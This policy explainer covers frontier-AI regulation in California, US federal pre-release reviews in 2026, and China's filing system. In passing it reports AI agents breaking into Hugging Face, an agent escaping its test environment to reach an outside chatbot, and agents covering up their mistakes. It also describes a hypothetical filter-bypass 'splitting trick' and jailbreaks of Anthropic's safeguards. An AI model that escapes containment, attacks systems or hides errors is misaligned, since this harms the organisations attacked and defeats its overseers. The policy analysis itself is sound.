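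Larkfield must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, Larkfield must also warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The theft of Heron's weights counts as such an incident only if it kills or injures someone or leads to a catastrophe as the act defines one. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and, from January 2027, publish an anonymised summary every year. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law.

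The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. They can tell the attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no rule. If an employee shows that a report contributed to being punished, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An engineer in the billing team who finds the flaw in Heron's filter has less protection. California's general whistleblower law covers employees who report a violation, but a dangerous model that complies with SB 53 may not involve one.

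Only the attorney general can seek the penalty of up to $1 million per violation for breaching these duties or the developer's own framework. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic spends $1 million on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes. The penalty clause names only large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model has duties but faces no fine for ignoring them.

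No official ever has to find Heron, or Larkfield's framework, adequate. Suppose the framework promises that an outside team will attack the filter before release. If the team makes its 300 failed attempts, Larkfield publishes a summary, and Heron comes out on June 1 with the splitting trick undiscovered, Larkfield has complied with the law. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, and Larkfield's praise for its filter would probably be exempt.

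### What California dropped from SB 1047

SB 1047 would not have required approval either. It would have made developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, using compute that cost at least $100 million, plan how to test for and prevent mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. It would also have imposed a legal duty to take reasonable care to avoid such harms, and the attorney general could have sued for damages when a company's failure caused one. Critics most disliked the new liability, a duty to build in a way to shut a model down, and a duty on cloud companies to check who their customers were (Singer and Phillips-Robins 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). Opponents called the shutdown duty technically infeasible and a barrier to open models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The complaint about open models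 was fair, because a developer cannot shut down copies of weights that it has published.

SB 53 left all three out. An early version kept a requirement for outside audits, but legislators removed that too. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to a California Legislature analysis. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to industry lobbying. In February 2026, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, predicted that audits might return under California's next governor (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026).

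After the Hugging Face breach, Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws, and in November a panel of four experts recommended reviving much of what the state had dropped. The table draws on accounts of that advice in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* and Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

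| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Panel's advice, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | The developer's own plan, plus a legal duty of reasonable care | The developer's own published framework | Baseline standards that the state sets for every company |
| Outside audit | Required | Not required, but large developers disclose any outside testing | Required, by auditors whom the state licenses |
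| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down | No duty | The developer must show that it can, and the state can order it in an emergency |
| Incident reports | Required | Within 15 days, with a high bar | Within 48 hours, for more kinds of incident |
| Approval before release | No | No | No |

New York and Illinois have passed laws modeled on SB 53. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and puts oversight in a new office within its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers.

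### The law's first year

In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues reviewed SB 53 a year after it passed. By then, dangers that were hypothetical when Newsom signed the bill had occurred, such as models finding unknown software flaws and breaking into other organisations' databases. They call SB 53 a critical first step and say that California needs more evaluators, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to the prospect of AI that fully automates AI research.

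They defend the law mainly as a way of producing evidence. So far it has produced little that the public can see, although its first anonymised summary of incidents is not due until January 2027. The public learned of the best-known incident from its victim, Hugging Face. In September OpenAI released six reports of troubling behaviour by its agents, including covering up mistakes. Companies sometimes disclose more than SB 53 requires, which is to their credit, but officials cannot learn from those disclosures what less candid companies leave out.

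On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but told state investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Not all of these were successful attacks, and no court has tested the claim. If the figures are right, a state investigation uncovered more than 50 incidents that OpenAI had not made public. OpenAI may still have broken no reporting rule, because SB 53 sets a high bar for which incidents must be reported.

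IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that the suit's two claims rest on older, general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. SB 53 looks like a poor fit, probably because its duties depend on catastrophic risk. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, that would come to $200,000 per defendant, so the more serious demands are a court order to change OpenAI's practices and the surrender of any profits from them. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

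*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had predicted this kind of enforcement. It argued that because the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance, California would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

### Who licenses the auditors, and who pays them?

Regular audits are the obvious remedy. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed in September 2026, set up two tiers of auditor. From 2029, anyone who audits a company's AI for compliance with state law must register with the state's Government Operations Agency. Auditors who can show expertise in assessing AI risks may also apply to become independent verification organisations, a credential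 that the agency can suspend or withdraw. An auditor may not have a financial interest in the company, check its own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at that company in the past 12 months.

No company has to hire an auditor. The law instead offers an incentive. If someone later sues over harm from a model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The audit report must state whether the company kept to its internal safety standards. A clean report on Larkfield would therefore mean that it ran the tests it had promised, but not that Heron is safe.

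Federal proposals would make outside checks compulsory. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license independent organisations to assess companies' practices and their response to the risks they find (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Anthropic has pitched a rival bill (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). Under that bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess companies and their models. They would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing an assessment if they found an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Companies could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft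 "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic's draft and the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a federal bill, would both override some state laws, including California's. The Act's effect on state law was already disputed when the draft came out. Either proposal could replace California's audit rules before the state finishes writing them.

A ban on paying for results deals with only part of the conflict of interest. An auditor who fails Heron may not get Larkfield's contract next year, even if this year's fee is fixed. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. AI auditors already face a similar conflict. Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under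 soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that they can keep working with them.

California's panel suggests that the state might choose each company's auditor. Economists including Esther Duflo tested a version of this in Gujarat, India, where factories used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were far less likely to pass a factory that broke the limits, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so the results can't be attributed to random assignment alone, and pollution is easier to measure than the safety of a model.

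Assigning auditors would not remove their incentive to please a possible future employer. California's 12-month rule restricts people who move from a company to its auditor, but not auditors who hope to move to the company. The field is small and people often change sides. One person who worked on the Carnegie review has gone to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, and another has gone to Anthropic, which has to file them.

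OpenAI proposes that the government do the testing. Its blueprint for a federal law, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models and recommend fixes, but "not to approve or block deployments". A government tester would not depend on the company for future contracts. The blueprint is unclear about what should happen if CAISI's tests suggest that a model is too dangerous to release.

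### Examiners inside the company

An auditor who visits once a year mostly sees the records the company has kept, and might never have found an incident described in California's complaint. On September 20, an agent allegedly escaped its test environment during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before staff intervened.

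Someone working on site could have asked about it the same day. On September 12, Amodei published an essay urging slower development, and six days later Newsom told his panel to consider requiring each frontier company to host an independent verification organisation in its laboratory, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. Anthropic backed the general idea in December, when Kaplan's proposals included auditors working inside the companies.

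An unsigned policy paper that circulated in Washington in November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), proposes federal examiners instead of private auditors. It compares them to the officials who oversee big banks and nuclear plants, and to the Pentagon staff who work inside weapons factories. A team at each leading developer would have full access to the company's facilities and models and would review safeguards while the company was still building the model. The team would deal with national security but not content moderation or business decisions.

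The paper's other main proposal is a common hazard scale for the examiners to check against. Government scientists sort nuclear facilities into hazard categories and laboratories into biosafety levels, and each level has its own required precautions. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would produce an equivalent for AI within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Without a common scale, examiners at Larkfield could only check whether the company was following its own policy. Six months looks optimistic, because biosafety levels rest on decades of experience with laboratory accidents and known diseases.

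The paper does not require the examiners' consent for a release, and examiners can find problems without getting them fixed in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. They had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time. Examiners who spend years in one company may also come to see things as its staff do, though rotating them every few years would help.

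### A weak framework, faithfully followed

The main objection to rules for companies is that a developer can write an undemanding framework, follow it fully and still release a dangerous model. The low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave to companies' frameworks suggest that many were undemanding in 2025. Newsom himself said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

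SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise little. Larkfield would break the law if it committed to ten days of outside attacks on its filter and stopped after seven, but if it had committed only to "appropriate testing", the attorney general would struggle to show a violation. The 30-day rule leaves another gap, because Larkfield could discover in late May that its framework forbids releasing Heron, amend the framework, release the model on June 1 and publish its reasons at the end of June.

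Defenders reply that regulators should begin with broad principles and turn them into firm rules as they learn. A principle might require Larkfield to keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low. A rule might require three outside teams to attack the filter for 20 business days, some of them by splitting requests. The rule is easier to check, but it doesn't account for new ways around the filter. GovAI's *From Principles to Rules* (2024) takes this position, arguing that companies are best placed to invent safety practices while the risks are changing quickly. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* similarly argues that disclosure leaves room for experiment where technical requirements or approval would not. SB 53 offers some support for this view, because the part that has aged worst is its most precise number, the 10^26 threshold.

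However, the GovAI researchers attached the conditions that regulators closely oversee how companies apply the principles and urgently build up their own expertise. California adopted the principles but gave no one the job of telling Larkfield that its framework is poor. Some rules would also go out of date slowly because they don't depend on how models work next year, such as a duty to give outside testers a copy of the model without its filter, or to report every escape from a test environment within 48 hours. Lawmakers could write these into law now and keep the definition of a dangerous ability flexible.

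California has begun to move from principles to rules, since the panel wants the state to set the baseline. The shift came 14 months after SB 53 was signed, which is quick for a legislature, but the break-in at Hugging Face drove it, rather than anything companies filed under the law. The recommendations are not yet bills, and legislators return to Sacramento on December 7.

Even under a good baseline, the company decides whether to release. Suppose the state required tests with split requests, and the auditors reported on May 20 that the trick worked. Larkfield could still launch on June 1. If an attack followed, the audit could be used against it in a lawsuit, and that risk would deter some companies. But the month's head start brings in $100 million, and the fine for breaking the rule would be at most $1 million per violation. Even the $10 million maximum that legislators removed would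 have been a tenth of the gain.

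## What happened when governments began reviewing models before release?

No California official could have ordered Larkfield to hold Heron back, even after a bad audit. In June 2026 federal officials got two real developers to hold models back, although Congress had passed no law on releasing AI models. Both companies have published accounts, and a Commerce Department official has testified about what happened. Much of the other evidence comes from reporters' unnamed sources, who often contradict one another.

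### From Mythos to an abandoned draft

Anthropic imposed the first restriction itself. In April it gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and institutions, warning that the model was too good at finding software flaws to distribute widely. By June about 200 firms, including Apple, Google, Cisco and Microsoft, had access through this programme, called Project Glasswing (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Outside testers were less alarmed. Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* notes that the UK AI Security Institute rated Mythos the best model at hacking tasks but did not find it dramatically ahead on every test. AISLE, a security company, found that open models could detect many of the flaws Anthropic had publicised.

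The government already had a testing body, CAISI, which signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release. They do not let it block a release. MeriTalk reports that CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

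Some officials wanted a broader scheme. In early May the New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that the White House was discussing an executive order on reviewing models before release. Some of those involved wanted the government to get first access to new models but no power to block them. A White House official called the talk of an order "speculation". According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, Trump had a draft ready to sign later that month but dropped it, saying he did not want the government to slow innovation.

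According to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, Trump planned to sign a draft on May 21 but reportedly backed out after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. The draft would have let officials examine a model for up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. Opponents had compared the idea to the FDA's approval of drugs, but both the draft and the version Trump signed on June 2 were voluntary. The signed version cut the period to 30 days and gave the Commerce Secretary a role. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought the two versions were otherwise practically the same.

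### What section 3 of the order provides

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave federal agencies 60 days, until August 1, to build a scheme with four parts, as the text in the Federal Register sets out:

- **Benchmark.** The Treasury Secretary, the NSA's director and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. They share assessments with developers "as appropriate".
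- **Designation.** The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
- **Access.** Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners.
- **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together select who gets the model early, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as power and water.

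The order gives officials the model for up to 30 days and does not call for any decision. It also has no provision for what happens if the testers find something alarming. Suppose Larkfield wants to give Heron to water utilities on May 15 and to everyone else on June 1. Officials could test it from April 15 until the utilities got it. If they found the splitting trick on May 10, Larkfield would decide what to do about it.

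The scheme covers only hacking, so it would miss a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that foreign companies may also be reluctant to hand their models to an American intelligence agency.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit applies only to what officials may do under section 3. Section 5 preserves the powers that departments have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports, which it used ten days later.

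### Nineteen days without Fable

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards and passed questions about hacking or biology to an older model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK institute, private groups and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

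The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It was an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence to export a particular product. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable or Mythos. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The directive was the government's first use of export controls to keep foreigners from a frontier model, according to Mondaq.

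Reuters saw a copy of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter and reported that the reason given was officials' fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details and that the only evidence it had received was verbal.

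The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic then gave the attack task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

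Officials described a much worse problem in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. An unnamed senior official blamed the export controls on the company's "recklessness" in responding. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call had included no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

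The two accounts of the workaround can't both be right. Anthropic's is easier to check because it names the models the company tested, but Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down. Londoño (2026) complains in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that the government had published no expert evaluation by mid-July.

Two weeks of talks followed, during which Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that the work had "yielded significant progress" and that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick publicly said his department had worked to ensure the model's "alignment"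 with American interests, but that is not a standard another developer could test a model against.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing for joint tests. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began drafting a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. It rates how much ability an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack the jailbreak works for, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score very low on added ability. If the scale had been agreed by June, Anthropic and the government could have argued about the technique's severity rather than the company's attitude.

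### GPT-5.6 and the "green light"

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. It announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that, at the government's request, it would instead start with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. In the same post, OpenAI argued that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems.

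The details of the request are less certain. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) relies on an unnamed source to identify the two White House offices that made it, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lutnick also spoke to Sam Altman and, according to a source, wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that about 20 organisations took part in the preview. OpenAI sent officials a list of customers and got feedback on it, but the criteria are unknown, according to a WIRED story reposted by the University of Georgia as *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

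CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and that night the company announced that it would launch the model publicly on July 9. A White House official disputed the description in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

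### The secret framework

The administration finished the framework by the beginning of August and has not published it. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in mid-October, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress writes that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to the UK institute, which had helped test Fable.

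CBS News points out that neither officials nor companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place. One review since August is public because Altman said in early September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive". He told Axios that working closely with the American and British institutes would become more important as models improved. OpenAI did not have to disclose how long the review lasted or what the testers found. When the company shelved the later GPT-6.1 Astra, it cited its own safety standards.

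Since then the administration has relied more on companies to check themselves. On September 29 Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House accord on internal safety teams and outside auditors, which also asks each company's board to appoint a committee to oversee them. Trump called it "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge. In October NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government, for handling agents that escape their controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

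### Days lost

| Model | Who could use it during the restriction | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | No customers | 19 days, June 12 to July 1 |
| Mythos 5 | No partners until June 26, then about 100 approved organisations | 14 days for approved organisations, longer for other partners |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 approved organisations | 13 days, June 26 to July 9 |

Thirteen days is a short delay, and it did not cause OpenAI to lose its lead over Chinese developers. But the thirteen days don't include the time before June 26, when officials were already previewing the model. Cabinet-level officials were also dealing with only two companies, which sent senior staff to Washington, and other companies can't expect that much attention.

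Fable's 19-day withdrawal probably did more harm than its length suggests, because customers had already built the model into their work. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, has sued over the directive, saying that its Canadian teams lost access. Customers waiting for a new model can keep using the old one, but those who lose a model on a Friday evening may have nothing ready to replace it. If the government intervenes, a planned delay before release disrupts customers less than a withdrawal three days after it.

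Foreign defenders waited longest for access to Mythos 5. When the model became available again on June 26, only approved American organisations could use it, and four days later Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including those abroad.

### Safety gained

The benefit of the Fable shutdown depends on which account of the Amazon report is true. If the technique gave attackers only what Kimi K2.7 already gave them, then blocking it protected nobody, and the new filter caused more refusals of ordinary programmers' harmless requests. If it gave them Mythos's full abilities, officials stopped something serious after three days.

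CAISI could settle the matter, since it tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers found both "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's testers saw little wrong with the safeguards that other officials had treated as an emergency. But the quotation comes from the company they were testing, and there is no public CAISI report to check it against. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to De Mooy. The public therefore knows less about the government's tests of these models than about its tests of far weaker models in 2024.

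After the launch, OpenAI's Altman said the company had made "many changes" following discussions with the government, whose technical abilities he called "impressive" (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)). That is some evidence that the review improved the model, but he did not say what had changed, and he had reason to compliment officials who would also see his next model. The government's testers were also adding to extensive work by OpenAI, which had already used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, to search for jailbreaks automatically.

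The review did not address the danger that appeared the day after the launch, when OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face. Some of those agents were running on GPT-5.6 Sol with its refusals reduced.

It is also unclear how much defenders gained from the staged release. About twenty organisations had access to GPT-5.6 for 13 days, but neither OpenAI nor the government has said how many flaws those organisations fixed. Anthropic's promises may be more useful than either delay, because government testers would get the safeguards as well as the model before a broad release.

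### Was it approval in practice?

The Center for American Progress argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The best evidence is the July testimony of Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, before a House committee. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway, S&P Global (2026) reports. Because Kessler issues the licences, companies that hear this from him are unlikely to regard the next request as optional.

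The administration says that the order is voluntary and that it used export controls, a separate power, because of a specific risk. Kessler testified that the June letter rested on the government's own evaluation of that risk. A source told Axios that officials intervened over GPT-5.6 because it had "Mythos-like" abilities, not because they had decided to be stricter in general. Meta and SpaceXAI released updated models in the same week as GPT-5.6, and Axios mentioned no government hold on either.

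The Anthropic case fits the licensing argument less well than critics suggest. Londoño concludes that companies that refuse the tests will probably face retaliation, but Anthropic had not refused them. It gave the government access to Fable before the launch and still faced export controls. Unnamed sources told FOX Business that officials had described the launch as the first test case for the new order, but the framework was still two months from completion, so Anthropic had no procedure to follow. Under a licensing system, a company that passes gets permission it can rely on, an assurance Anthropic did not get by cooperating.

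On the scale from no duty to approval, Anthropic faced a government power to stop a model already on sale. OpenAI faced something closer to approval, since it had a finished model it wanted to release and waited until officials were satisfied.

The export power also has a gap, because a developer that can check nationality could keep serving Americans. The June letter barred access by foreign persons, and became a complete ban only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect data on citizenship, according to Mondaq. A developer that can check nationality would still lose its foreign customers and the work of its foreign employees, which would be enough to deter most companies.

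### Political discretion

Anthropic, the company that Commerce shut down, was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to end the company's $200 million contract unless it dropped its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries. A federal judge called the designation "Orwellian", but in April an appeals court declined to lift it.

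That history makes retaliation plausible but doesn't prove it. OpenAI also had to restrict a model, despite its better relations with the administration, and the controls on Anthropic ended in less than three weeks. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. It worries more that the same discretion would let a president hold up one company's model while clearing that of a rival in which his family had invested, or let only one political party have a powerful model before an election. Nobody has shown that either has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out because the standard and the list of reviews are secret.

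The government's decision process is stronger evidence for the complaint about discretion than the Pentagon feud is. Kessler testified that the June letter did not go through interagency review, and that such letters don't need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications do. The officials who spoke to FOX Business justified the controls partly by citing a loss of trust in Anthropic, which no test can measure. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies. House members had already written to Lutnick on June 18 about what they called a significant new application of export-control powers (Rep. Liccardo's office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

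Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute and opposes approval, thinks this arrangement may be worse than an "FDA for AI". The FDA has to tie its decisions to specific risks, explain those decisions, hear objections and stay within the powers Congress defined. Developers of frontier models had none of those protections in June. In October, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a second Cato article, welcomed the accord but found that it also left unclear when the government may intervene and with which tools.

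Others accept the review but want its rules made public. De Mooy points out that the government published the key lengths that triggered export rules for encryption while keeping its own methods classified. Officials could publish the kinds of hacking ability that make a model "covered", give developers a written decision, and report each year how many models they reviewed and how long the reviews took. The administration could fairly reply that developers would train for a published benchmark. That concern justifies keeping the test questions secret, but not withholding the number of reviews or their results.

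The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Because these centres take no money from AI developers, they would avoid the conflict of interest that private auditors face. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be a weaker check on the government than on the companies.

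Anthropic said on the night of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI asked for a repeatable process. Congress has bills before it that would make review compulsory, and they differ most on whether officials could refuse a release.

### China's filing system

China has reviewed AI services before launch since August 15, 2023, when its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect. A company that offers such a service to the public in mainland China must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials test the service themselves, and the company cannot launch until they accept the filing, so the process is more than the notification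 that "filing" implies. The official name in Washington also understates the government's role.

The main test covers what a model says. A standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, including violations of "core socialist values", discrimination and breaches of privacy. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 or more must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of harmless ones. The last rule stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. Under the standard, companies should also watch for uses such as writing malware or making biological weapons, but there is no pass mark for these. A model as good at hacking as Mythos could therefore pass if it met the content thresholds.

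The measures set no deadline for the filing decision. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, and that passing took months. That is only one company's experience, but the wait was several times longer than the delay to GPT-5.6. The regulator reported that it had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. It does not publish how many it rejected. Applications built on a model that has already passed go through a lighter registration with local officials.

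China discloses more than the United States about its review standard and which services have passed. Chinese developers can read the pass marks and run the test themselves before applying, while American developers have to ask whether their models are covered. The American review examines far fewer models and focuses on a more dangerous capability. Neither government has to explain a refusal publicly.

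China's rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempt research and services not offered to people there. This helps explain how GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 could lack the guardrails against hacking that American models have, despite China's compulsory review. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report by a Chinese-led group of experts with contributors from Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, recommends something closer to CAISI's tests. It calls for dangerous-capability evaluations and red-teaming before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. The report is not an official Chinese government position. Its survey of 24 countries found that most had set up institutions to oversee AI but were weaker at testing models and checking that companies comply.

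## Who could stop a release, and what if the regulator is late?

The export power used to shut down Fable in June is still available. When the Commerce Department lifted the controls, it reserved the right to reconsider, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Congress wrote that power to control what Americans send abroad, and it is poorly suited to deciding whether a model is safe. Legislators have since proposed several replacements, and the European Union has had its own power since August.

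| Design and status | What triggers it | Who decides | Who must show what | Time limit | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (law) | A breach of the rules, or serious concern about a systemic risk | European Commission | The Commission must substantiate its concern | None, and release does not wait | EU courts |
| US export controls (law) | Commerce decides that exporting a model needs a licence | Commerce Department | The company must apply for the licence | None on the order | Very limited |
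| American AI Security Act (bill) | First release of a covered model, or release after a substantial change | NSA | The NSA makes recommendations and the developer carries them out | 30 days, plus 30 at most, then release | General law on agency decisions |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Compute above a threshold | Energy Department | The developer must take part in testing | Release waits for compliance | General law on agency decisions |
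| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | The Secretary must support the order with adequate evidence | Order lapses after 45 days, or 90 if final | Federal court in Washington, after a final order |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | An incident that has already happened | Homeland Security Secretary | The Secretary determines that it happened, and the company can object afterwards | Five days to answer an objection, and silence means no | Federal appeals court in Washington |
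| Anthropic's draft (not introduced) | Near-term risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | A federal judge | Commerce must persuade the judge | None, and release goes ahead until the judge acts | The judge decides first |
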